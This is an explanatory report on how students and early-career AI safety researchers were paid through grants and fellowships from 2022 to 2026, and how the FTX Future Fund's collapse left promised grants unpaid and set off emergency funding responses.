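# The FTX collapse and the funding shocks to early-career AI safety researchers, 2022 to 2026

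## How newcomers to AI safety research were paid before the collapse

Before the collapse, the FTX Future Fund and the separate Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid students, career changers and people just out of research fellowships to work on AI safety. The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund that depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. In 2023 the LTFF ran short of money and answered applicants late.

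*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) defines AI safety as the field that tries to prevent negative outcomes from AI systems and to make AI beneficial to humanity. Much of the research concerns alignment, which means designing systems to follow their users' intentions. Outside the AI companies, much of the money for this work came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

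### The route into the field

Around 2021 and 2022, newcomers usually started alone, with online machine learning courses and a reading list on alignment. A common first structured step was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a seminar programme that took about five hours a week for eight weeks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The career guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) recommended exercises such as rebuilding the model from a published paper, and urged readers to ask funders to pay for the time. It said the LTFF would consider applications for self-study, tutoring, a laptop, a therapist or a degree, and that the form took an hour or two.

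The next step after self-study was a fellowship of a few months. One of the main fellowships was MATS, then called SERI MATS because the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) helped to run it. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) invited applications for that summer from people who knew the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals. Fellows would read part-time for four weeks and then spend two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. If that went well, they would do eight weeks of full research in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September. They received $6,000 after the trial and $16,000 at the end, as well as housing and office space.

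The organisers said that concerns about financial stability and low risk tolerance were among the ordinary barriers that kept capable people out, and they wanted to reduce both. A commenter pointed out that their design worked against this, because an undergraduate whose trial went badly would find out in mid-July, when the summer's other opportunities were gone. Cautious students might therefore not apply.

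Some fellows were then selected for an extension phase, in which they received support to continue their research for further months. In the spring of 2022 this arrangement was still loose. Kidd and colleagues said only that they were happy to keep funding promising fellows, at the mentors' discretion. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, later gave $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for a London extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley. The grant covered office space and operations support, so the money for fellows' living costs presumably came from elsewhere.

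When the support stopped, the fellow needed a job, a PhD place or a grant. Jobs in alignment were few, and there were hardly any established employers for the more theoretical kinds of research. In *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (October 2022), the organisers of the next MATS cohort expected fellows to join an existing organisation, continue in academia, or apply to the LTFF or the FTX Future Fund as independent researchers. The LTFF was also paying the stipends, because SERI had no money of its own for them. Fellows who chose independent research would therefore apply either to the FTX Future Fund, which had about a month left, or to the same fund that had just paid their stipends.

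### What a personal grant was

A personal grant was a sum of money for one person to study or do research for a fixed period, typically three to twelve months. When it paid for study or trial research before entering a new field, it was a career-transition grant. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, reported what the LTFF had paid for in the second half of 2021. Five of the AI grants show the range:

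| Purpose | Length | Sum | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by someone with a strong record | 6 months | $90,000 | $15,000 |
| Apprenticeship with an established alignment researcher | 9 months | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| A tool for inspecting the parts of a neural network | 3 months | $14,125 | about $4,700 |
| Safety research with a university group at Oxford | 10 months | $19,020 | about $1,900 |
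| A project on the speed of AI progress, by a recent graduate | 3 months | $4,800 | $1,600 |

Some of the smaller grants may have covered part-time work. The sums also overstate how well grantees were paid, because grantees were self-employed and nobody had to give them notice, sick pay or severance. Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked how people managed this, and Americans living on grants replied that $50,000 in grants was worth clearly less than a $50,000 salary. They paid the employer's share of payroll tax themselves, bought their own health and disability insurance, and could not claim unemployment insurance when the money ended. In other countries, the value of a grant depended on the tax code. A grantee in Brazil found that the grant was exempt from income tax, while one in Australia found that the exemption there covered only full-time students at a school, college or university.

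Grant funding worked very well for some people. Wentworth (2021) reports in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that he expected to make about $90,000 that year, set his own research agenda, and spent about a day on each application. Decisions typically took about a month. His first grant came about a year after he quit his job as a data scientist, though he thought a newcomer with a clear aim could get one in a few months. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is a less happy account, by a researcher who had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds, including the LTFF, then rejected him, and he knew of no other promising source. His budget of $5,000 a month had to cover his social insurance and savings for periods without funding.

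In August 2022, Steven Byrnes, a researcher living on grants in the United States, argued in reply to Wagner that winning one grant is strong evidence that you can win another, since you now have an extra year of experience and better connections. He made an exception for a decline in funding across the field, which he thought unlikely in the near future. Linch Zhang, then a manager at the LTFF, mostly agreed but thought the argument was overstated for first grants. He reasoned that a funder may sensibly pay for a trial when the person has only a 20% chance of turning out to be excellent, and that most such trials will not lead to a renewal. He urged people on three-month or one-year grants not to consider them as secure as a normal job.

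### Six months, month by month

The main concern for someone in this position was runway, the number of months they could continue on the money they had. As an illustration, a fellow might leave a programme in December with $5,000 in savings and a $30,000 grant for January to June, and spend $5,000 a month including tax and insurance. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021) reports that the LTFF's parent organisation aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and on all of them within 42. Payment typically took another three and a half weeks after the decision, and could take six.

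The fellow waits until 1 May to apply for a second six-month grant, because a renewal is easier to win with some results to show.

| Date | What happens | Runway if the answer is on time | Runway if it is two months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The grant begins | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1 February | Research | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 March | Research | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1 April | The fellow writes up first results and asks for references | 4 months | 4 months |
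| 1 May | The fellow applies for a second grant | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1 June | On time: approval came on 22 May. Late: no news | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 July | The first grant is over. On time: the new money came in mid-June | 7 months | 1 month |
| 1 August | Late: approval came on 22 July, but the money is two weeks away | 6 months | 0 |

So even a successful applicant has two weeks with no money. A rejection is much worse. If it comes on time, on 22 May, the fellow has ten weeks of money left to find something else. If it comes two months late, the fellow has nine days. The slowest decision and payment in the fund's estimates add up to twelve weeks, so the new money would arrive on 24 July, a week before the savings ran out. To get it before the first grant ended and avoid spending savings, the fellow would have to apply by about 8 April, just over three months into a six-month grant.

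Bridge funding covers living and research costs between one paid position and the next. The LTFF sometimes provided something close to it, such as $8,000 over five months for a doctoral student in AI governance who had what the fund called a hole in their finances. Some grantees also created their own by making a grant last longer. Peter Hartree, who received $60,000 for six months of independent study and projects, commented under the report by Bergal and colleagues that he was spending less than expected and that the money would last him eleven months. The doctoral student's grant, at $1,600 a month, would have left little room to save this way.

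### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Most of its AI safety money went to organisations, with a median grant of about $257,000 according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. It also reached newcomers by funding programmes, including $1,008,127 for the second MATS cohort (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*), and by giving individuals about $4.8 million directly over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, 2022). The funding for individuals was mainly for graduate study but also covered one-off steps to build a career (*Open Philanthropy’s Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the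 Long-Term Future*).

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the natural place for a newcomer to apply. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and later became one of several funds under the name EA Funds. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. Volunteers chose the grants. There were five in December 2020, when the fund invited questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020). Three of them helped write the fund's report on late 2021, including Asya Bergal, who had become its chair.

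The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019, and most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It usually ran two rounds a year and made larger grants, mostly to organisations, with a median of about $100,000 in AI safety. A newcomer was more likely to receive its money indirectly, through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

The Future Fund was the newest of the four and had by far the most ambitious plans. The FTX Foundation launched it in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it intended to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* (2022).

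The funding behind these four sources partly overlapped. At the end of 2021 the LTFF received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, these grants were nearly twice what the LTFF had paid out in the previous half-year. Bergal expected that small donors would no longer be enough and that the fund would rely mainly on larger funders. An applicant who tried the LTFF after Open Philanthropy rejected them got a second opinion, but from a fund that Open Philanthropy partly financed.

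### From three rounds a year to open applications

The LTFF needed that money because it was growing fast. In 2020 it still took applications in three fixed rounds, and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million from 211 applications. *Apply to EA Funds now* (2021) listed the following year's deadlines as 7 March, 13 June and 3 October, with decisions 26 days after each. Applicants knew when to expect an answer, but someone whose fellowship ended in mid-October would have waited about twenty weeks, until 4 March, unless the fund agreed to treat the case as urgent. EA Funds had also cut its minimum grant from $10,000 to $1,000, so it could fund very small personal projects.

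The Long-Term Future Fund received 129 applications in its March 2021 round. Bergal (2021), in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, expected to approve $1.5 million to $2 million, three to four times as much as in any of the previous five rounds. The average request had risen to about $80,000, from about $50,000 in April 2019. She attributed the growth mostly to more people applying, and did not think the fund had lowered its bar, the quality score below which it rejects an application. When a fund has less money, it has to raise its bar and reject some applications it would have approved a year earlier.

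In June 2021 the LTFF dropped the rounds and let people apply at any time. One commenter on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* welcomed the change because they knew people who had wanted a grant, found no round open, and gone off to do something they considered less valuable. In the second half of 2021 the fund made grants to 34 recipients, as many grants as in all of 2020, for a total of about $2.1 million. It accepted 54% of the applications that it did not dismiss at first sight as off-topic. (It went back to fixed rounds, as a trial, only for early 2025, as Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024), in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, explained.)

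Open applications also meant that a handful of part-time managers now had to meet a separate deadline for each applicant, all year round. Few people seem to have worried about money in August 2022. When a reader said 54% looked high and asked whether far more people should be applying, Zhang agreed and said that a lack of great applications was limiting the LTFF more than a lack of funds.

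## The Future Fund's grants to students and new researchers in 2022

Money looked plentiful in August 2022 partly because of the Future Fund, which had been making grants for about six months. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, ran it at the start with the philosopher William MacAskill, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The other major donors, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all held senior posts at FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so the fund would lose all four donors at once if the business failed.

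*Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) described the team's main aim for the year as testing ways of giving that could work on a very large scale. The team was especially keen on projects that might one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A grant of $10,000 for a student's summer of study was far below that scale, but nearly half of the grants the team had made by June were for less than $50,000.

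### Three ways to get a grant

The Future Fund's open call ran from 28 February to 21 March 2022. Individuals could apply for themselves as well as for organisations. The team funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications, or 4%, though applications close to its main priorities had a much higher success rate. It decided on most applications within about two weeks, but the work took roughly twice as long as the team had hoped. The team never held another open call.

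The team also made 25 grants and investments that it had found itself. Many of these staff-led grants were very large, such as $15 million to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The third route was regranting, in which the fund gave outside individuals a budget and let them recommend grants, which it then checked and paid. A pilot began in February with about 20 people. By April there were more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund had set aside over $100 million for them to use by the end of September. More than 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants on a short form.

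*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June. Of these, 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI.

| Route | Grants and investments | Money | Of which AI | AI money | Under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M | 6 |
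| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | 3 |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 119 |

(The sums are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.)

Regrantors made 110 of the 119 grants under $50,000 and 60 of the 76 AI grants. The open call, the only route with a public application form, produced six grants under $50,000 across all fields. In practice, a newcomer who wanted a few months' money from the Future Fund had to get it through a regrantor.

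### One regrant from start to finish

Beckstead and colleagues cited one biosecurity regrant as an example of why speed mattered. Regrants for AI safety went through the same process.

A regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, thought it was promising, and offered to fund Leach to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer soon, so the regrantor sent the Future Fund a grant recommendation. The grant came to $175,000.

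The staff mainly checked grants for potential harm, conflicts of interest on the regrantor's part, and fit with the foundation's charitable mission and tax status, as leopold and Beckstead (2022) explained in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*. They did not reassess whether Leach was worth the money. They usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours, and they approved this one within 24. After approval, they arranged the payment. Leach accepted the grant and did not join the law firm.

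Regrantors could recommend grants up to a set budget, but they never held the money. Every payment had to come from the fund, so even a grantee with a regrantor's full support depended on the FTX Foundation being able to pay.

This was much faster than the LTFF's 21-day target. The 72 hours do not include the regrantor's work beforehand or the time the money took to arrive, so the actual difference was smaller than these figures suggest. It could still matter a great deal to someone with a month of money left.

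The fund also paid regrantors, based on how many grants they made, how good these were, and partly on whether the fund itself later supported the same projects. Regrantors could recommend people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. A private donor who funded alignment researchers had asked the fund to allow this in the comments on the programme's announcement, because a ban would have blocked several of the donor's most promising grants.

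### Students, career changers and ML Safety Scholars

By June, regrantors had made more than 30 grants for what the fund called talent development and career transition. They ranged from $1,450 to $175,000, and Leach's was the largest. One grant of $42,600 covered four months of salary and computing costs for alignment research, and another of $37,500 covered three months of AI safety research. These grants came to $10,650 and $12,500 a month, more than the LTFF had paid four of the five AI grantees in the earlier table.

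University students received more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Twenty such grants would cost between $60,000 and $400,000 in total. Beckstead and colleagues did not make clear whether the 30 career grants included these, so the two groups together numbered more than 30, and possibly more than 50.

The team thought these small grants were bringing in many of the new people entering its fields. It called the signs promising but said it was too early to tell, which was fair, since most of the grantees had only just started.

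A further regrant of up to $490,000 paid for ML Safety Scholars, a remote summer programme that taught undergraduates machine learning (ML) and then AI safety. TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) announced it on 4 May in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, only a few weeks after they saw a need for it. Teaching began on 20 June. Students needed to know some calculus and programming but no machine learning. They were to work 30 to 40 hours a week for nine weeks and receive $4,500 at the end, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. Full stipends for 100 students would have cost $450,000 of the grant.

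More than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in, according to Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Of those, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many students had assumed that the stated workload of 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Women were much more likely to leave than men, often because of other commitments or for personal, family or health reasons.

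Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend. The survey left out everyone who had dropped out, but it is fairly direct evidence that a lack of money was keeping capable students away. Woodside added that students could have applied for a personal grant to study alone, but that many found applying intimidating. The stipend also attracted a few people for the wrong reasons. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two seemed to have enrolled with no interest in the subject. He considered these problems minor compared with the benefit of including students who could not otherwise have taken part.

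Woodside was living on an LTFF grant for the first half of this work, so the programme drew on both funds. It did not run again in 2023.

### Little money, many decisions

The sizes of the grants in June show how little of the Future Fund's money went on small ones:

| Size of grant | Number | Share of all grants | Money | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 | 45% | $2M | 1.5% |
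| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | 39% | $20M | 15% |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | 16% | $109M | 83% |

The 119 small grants averaged about $17,000 and covered all of the fund's fields. Beckstead and colleagues did not say how many were for AI safety. Some were not for people early in their careers, including one to a nuclear risk expert for writing forecasting questions and one for prizes at a computer vision conference.

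When the Future Fund closed, a funder that wanted to replace its small grants would have needed only about as much money as the LTFF paid out in the second half of 2021, but would have had to make three and a half times as many decisions. Many would have been hard, because a student or career changer has little past work to judge. The Future Fund had divided this work among more than 100 regrantors, some of whom already knew the people they recommended, while the LTFF had only a few part-time managers.

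The Future Fund's own experience points the same way. Its staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regrants as on the open call, even though regrants were smaller on average, because the regrantors did most of the finding and judging. Programmes like ML Safety Scholars were another way to save effort, since a single decision by the fund paid for about 100 students. (Someone still had to read the 450 applications.)

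The Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, Fortune (2022) reported. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short notice on a cryptocurrency news site, treated the $160 million as the staff's commitments alone and added over $50 million from regrantors. The lower total fits the June figures better, because the fund had then made $132 million in grants and expected to make about $25 million more soon, for a total of $157 million. Neither figure shows how much had gone to individuals or how much the fund had paid out. Some of the money was also meant to reach newcomers indirectly, including $3.9 million the fund listed for the LTFF.

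The public lists of grants do not fill this gap. In September a reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, had disappeared from the fund's website, and asked why. By December the lists survived only in the Internet Archive. In Smith (2022), *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, the questioner thought the lists seemed too short, and someone replied that the listed grants added up to $132,745,920. That is well below $160 million, so the lists probably leave out many of the later grants.

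### Who could reach the money

Some readers worried from the start about who would benefit. One applicant wrote in March that a small team judging many short proposals in a hurry might rely on reputation and so favour people at elite universities or well-known effective altruist organisations. Most of the applications that interested the team came from people already in its fields or in effective altruism. The team had hoped to attract technology founders from outside these groups, and concluded that this part of the experiment had gone worse than expected.

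Two commenters on the June update thought the team should not read much into that result. One doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to hear of the fund and develop a good proposal. The other, Minh Nguyen, had connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, but found out about the fund only by chance, through a retweet in mid-April, after the call had closed.

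After March, outsiders had an even harder time, because the fund kept the names of its regrantors secret. It had good reasons to do so. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, expected that people on a public list would be overwhelmed with requests. Another reader feared that applicants would search for the one regrantor willing to fund a harmful project. A third feared that regrantors would wonder whether every new acquaintance was after their money, but also pointed out that the open call had balanced the secrecy by giving strangers somewhere to apply, and asked how the fund would find such people now. In October someone was still asking whether it was acceptable to approach a regrantor.

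Even people who knew a regrantor could be out of luck, since more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. Clearer Thinking offered one way around the problem by using its regranting programme to run a competition, in which it assessed over 630 proposals and chose 37 finalists. (Manifund, which later copied the regranting model, publishes the regrantor's name with every grant.)

In the comments on the June update, Zhang reminded readers that people who knew no regrantor could still apply to the LTFF. He said the fund was keen to receive applications from people who might be great at technical AI safety research, and was better equipped to assess them than many regrantors were on their own.

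## November 2022: promised grants that were never paid

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research held much of its wealth in FTT, a token issued by FTX (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX had lent Alameda more than half of the $16 billion it held in deposits (Williams, *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*). Customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars, and FTX stopped paying them. The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some reports date the resignation to 11 November, probably because the team announced it at 02:04 Universal Time, when it was still the evening of the 10th in the United States (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud,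 and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The Future Fund's committed grants, which it had promised but not yet fully paid, lost their value within days. The fund had never disclosed an endowment, and its donors' wealth came largely from FTX and Alameda. Bankman-Fried's fortune had shrunk by nearly 94%. The staff who approved grants and arranged payments had left because they could no longer process grants and doubted that the businesses behind the money were legitimate. Beckstead and colleagues gave grantees an email address and promised to answer questions as best they could in their personal capacities.

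Treating the promise as a debt would hardly have helped, because FTX's new chief executive put repaying customers first. Five months later, FTX's representatives still declined to say whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value over 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. But it still had billions of dollars to give, and it said it would honour its existing commitments.

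### Who lost what

The Future Fund had promised some people grants but had not yet paid them. How much this hurt them depended on what they had done in the meantime. A student still planning a period of study could drop the plan, but someone who had already left a job or enrolled on a degree had bills to pay.

Other grantees had received part of their money. Suppose the fund had promised someone $30,000 for October to March and paid half at the start. At $5,000 a month, this person would run out of money at the end of December, seven weeks after the resignation. The LTFF estimated that it typically needed about that long to decide on an application and pay the grant.

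Some people were waiting for money that a Future Fund grantee was going to pass on to them. They had no agreement with the Future Fund and may not have known how much of the money the grantee had received. The 37 finalists in Clearer Thinking's competition may have been in this position.

Employees who had never applied for a grant could still lose their pay if their organisation had counted on the Future Fund. Even an employer that had received its grant might hesitate to pay wages from it, in case it had to return the money.

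Nobody has published a count of the people in each of these positions. Reuters used the fund's announcements to identify at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university research projects. Those figures include both paid and unpaid grants. One anonymous grantee estimated from the number of people in online groups that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That looks high, since the fund had made only 119 grants under $50,000 by June, across all fields and to recipients of all ages. It could be right only if regrantors made many small grants over the summer, or if the online groups included people with other kinds of funding.

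### A doctorate without funding

The best-documented case is that of Korbinian Kettnaker, who was studying the philosophy of computer science rather than AI safety. He began a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022 and expected it to take four years. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 towards tuition of about $33,600 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. At that winter's exchange rates, the grant would have covered both for a little under three years.

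The money had not arrived by November, but Kettnaker expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX, he did not at first realise it affected him. He told Reuters of a surreal moment when "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked."

His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, less than twelve weeks after the resignation. He found none, so he asked the college to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February. Reuters described this as dropping out, though a place on hold would allow him to return.

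An independent researcher who lost a grant of the same size would have had no tuition fees to pay and could have cut their living costs. But they would have had no institution to set a clear deadline and agree to hold their place, as Kettnaker's college did for him.

AI safety students and independent researchers have published very few first-hand accounts of losing a Future Fund grant. Some may have kept quiet because they had also received money that FTX could demand back. The anonymous grantee who spoke to Reuters had received more than $150,000 and was trying to return it. Others may have found a new grant or a job within weeks and seen no reason to write about it. As a result, most of the evidence about how newcomers to AI safety got through that winter comes from the people who were offering them money.

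### The first emergency grants

These grantees now needed another funder, but the largest one, Open Philanthropy, was pausing most new commitments in its longtermist areas, which it chose for their effect on the long-term future. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced the pause on 10 November. It covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky hoped to have more clarity within a month or so.

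During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still make grants that were urgent and very likely to meet its new standard, especially small ones, and would step in where its main grantees faced serious disruption. Its application forms stayed open, but it would not assess most of the applications it received, so the pause also delayed people with no connection to FTX. Karnofsky expected to ask many applicants to wait a month and then to fund them within three months. A newcomer with two months of savings would have run out of money before an approval in the third month.

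On 13 November, Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects, offered Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each in bridge funding (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). The application form took under ten minutes to fill in. The money came from Nonlinear's operating budget, its founders' personal funds and a few outside donors, although Nonlinear had itself just lost $250,000 in Future Fund money.

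By 4 December about 40 people or projects had applied and Nonlinear had approved about ten of the most urgent requests, according to Minh Nguyen, an intern who worked on the fund. About eight applicants needed an answer in less than a week, and one of them in less than three days. Nguyen was surprised that the applicants included projects he had used or applied to himself.

These numbers are small, but they are the most direct evidence of how little money some grantees had in reserve. Three weeks after the resignation, about a fifth of the applicants had said they could not wait even a week. Ten grants of under $10,000 come to less than $100,000, and each would have supported someone spending $5,000 a month for less than two months. Nonlinear later closed the fund and referred people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

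The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about 20 volunteers individual budgets for fast grants, and Jaan Tallinn, its main donor, doubled these budgets after the collapse. The budgets totalled about $4 million at the time of the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, far more than Nonlinear had, but the grants were for charitable organisations. A person working alone needed a charity willing to receive the money on their behalf, and setting that up takes time.

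Other offers were smaller or suited only a few people. The *AI Safety Microgrant Round* (2022) had $6,000, enough for three grants at the $2,000 maximum. Its organisers wanted projects that would help the field grow, because they expected most technical research to be too hard for them to evaluate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, offered five years of funding to PhD students working on existential risk from AI, including current students who would otherwise have no funding. Its deadline was 15 November, five days after the resignation.

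Some grantees had to consider looking for jobs instead of grants. High Impact Professionals' *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* (2022) invited them to join a directory, which the organisation would use to try to match them to openings. The small number of jobs in alignment limited how much this could help.

### Open Philanthropy's call for applications

On 16 November, six days into its pause, Open Philanthropy published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022). The post invited applications from anyone in Open Philanthropy's three longtermist areas who had not received some or all of a promised grant. People waiting for a regrant through another grantee could apply too, as could those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside. In reply to a reader's question, a staff member also encouraged grantees who still had plenty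 of runway to apply.

The form was short. Vael, a commenter who had filled it in, reported that applicants were instructed to write nothing new and to attach what they had sent to the Future Fund. This spared people in a crisis from having to write a new proposal. The form initially had a box for describing the grant in at most 150 words, but Vael later found that it had been removed. Vael assumed that Open Philanthropy would ask for more details later.

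Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace anyone's grant. It said it would judge each application by its usual standard, whether the work was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future, and give some weight to stability and continuity because the disruption was so sudden. It expected to turn down some applicants, possibly a sizeable fraction. It planned to answer urgent applications first if they seemed very likely to succeed. For cases nearer the borderline, it aimed to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if there was no urgency, but warned that it might take longer.

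On 28 December, six weeks after 16 November, a grantee with $5,000 in savings and monthly costs of $5,000 who had expected a Future Fund payment on 1 December would have had four days of money left, and the payment would still have taken time. It therefore mattered a great deal whether an applicant marked the case as urgent and whether Open Philanthropy found it easy to judge.

### How far the bar rose

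Karnofsky gave several reasons for raising the bar. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose from, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them. Its own assets had also fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and a growing number of people were seeking this kind of funding.

Some readers of his announcement disagreed about how Open Philanthropy should respond. One urged it to increase its longtermist spending considerably over the following year. Another replied that a project did not deserve support merely because FTX had funded it, and that funding weak projects for years would be a poor use of money. This commenter preferred exit grants of about three months, so that people could move on. A further suggestion was to ask the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and start with those,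 because a good deal of judgement had already gone into choosing them.

The argument for spending more was strongest if the shortage was temporary. A funder that expects more money later, for example from new donors, can reasonably lower its bar now so that good projects survive until then. If no such money is coming, lowering the bar only delays the rejections. Exit grants make some sense in both cases, because three months of funding costs little and gives people enough time to find a job or another funder.

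Open Philanthropy set its new funding bar by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders connected with FTX. Roughly, one grant ranked above another if Open Philanthropy would have chosen it over the other. The ranking relied on rough impact estimates and grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky and his colleagues then divided the list into tiers and looked at what it would cost to fund every grant down to a given tier.

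To decide what they could afford, they estimated how much they could spend each year if the available money were to last 20 to 50 years. If the money earns 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting sum each year uses it up in roughly 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in roughly 50.

On 30 January 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that it would fund everything in the top four tiers, which held about 40% of the dollars in its own longtermist grants over those 18 months. It would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, one of which was that a grant did not take much time to investigate. Including the fifth tier raised the share to about 70%. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate, which meant that about 45% of that grant money would no longer have qualified.

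That is a large change, but the percentages are shares of dollars, most of which had gone to organisations, so the share of individual applicants who would now fail may not be 45%. The condition on the fifth tier may have mattered more to newcomers. Judging an unproven student can take as long as judging a small organisation, for a much smaller grant, so a student's application could fail the condition even if it ranked just as high.

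Karnofsky also explained that spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the money within about 20 years. Open Philanthropy was therefore far from running out, and expected its longtermist funding to stay flat or rise. It held money back because it thought the number of good projects would grow faster than its capital over the next few years. That caution left less money for applicants in the winter of 2022, though applicants in later years presumably gained from it.

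Open Philanthropy's pause had ended around the end of December, about a month before this announcement. Someone waiting for public news that it was over could have lost all of January.

### What the call paid for

Five months after the call, a commenter asked how many grants had resulted and what they totalled, but nobody replied in the thread. Berger listed the programme among the highlights of 2022 but gave neither figure, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a total since.

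Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to individual Future Fund grantees for career transitions, according to a figure it updated in March 2024. It did not state how many people shared the money. At $5,000 a month, the total would cover about 150 months of living costs, enough for 50 people for three months or 25 people for six. Some recipients may have worked on biosecurity or community building, which the call for applications also covered.

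Grants to organisations and some other recipients came on top of this. One gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for research led by Professor Tom Goldstein on how neural networks generalise to data they were not trained on. This grant was nearly half as large as the total for individual career transitions.

The Future Fund's grants under $50,000 had totaled about $2 million by June, so the $753,162 was substantial for small personal grants, though very small compared with everything the Future Fund had awarded. The comparison is rough because many of the small grants had probably arrived in full before November and needed no replacement, while some people who received transition money had lost larger grants. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the collapse had left a "sizable funding gap" in areas including AI risk.

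### Whom the relief could miss

The main offers of money differed a good deal in who could apply, how much they could get and how soon:

| Source | Who could apply | Money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Future Fund grantees | Under $10,000 each | Days, for the most urgent |
| Open Philanthropy | Affected grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and community building | No stated limit | By the applicant's deadline, or about six weeks if not urgent |
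| Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast grants | Charities and projects hosted by charities | About $4 million in all | Faster than its usual rounds |
| *AI Safety Microgrant Round* | Projects to help the AI safety field grow | Up to $2,000 each, $6,000 in all | Applications by 1 December |

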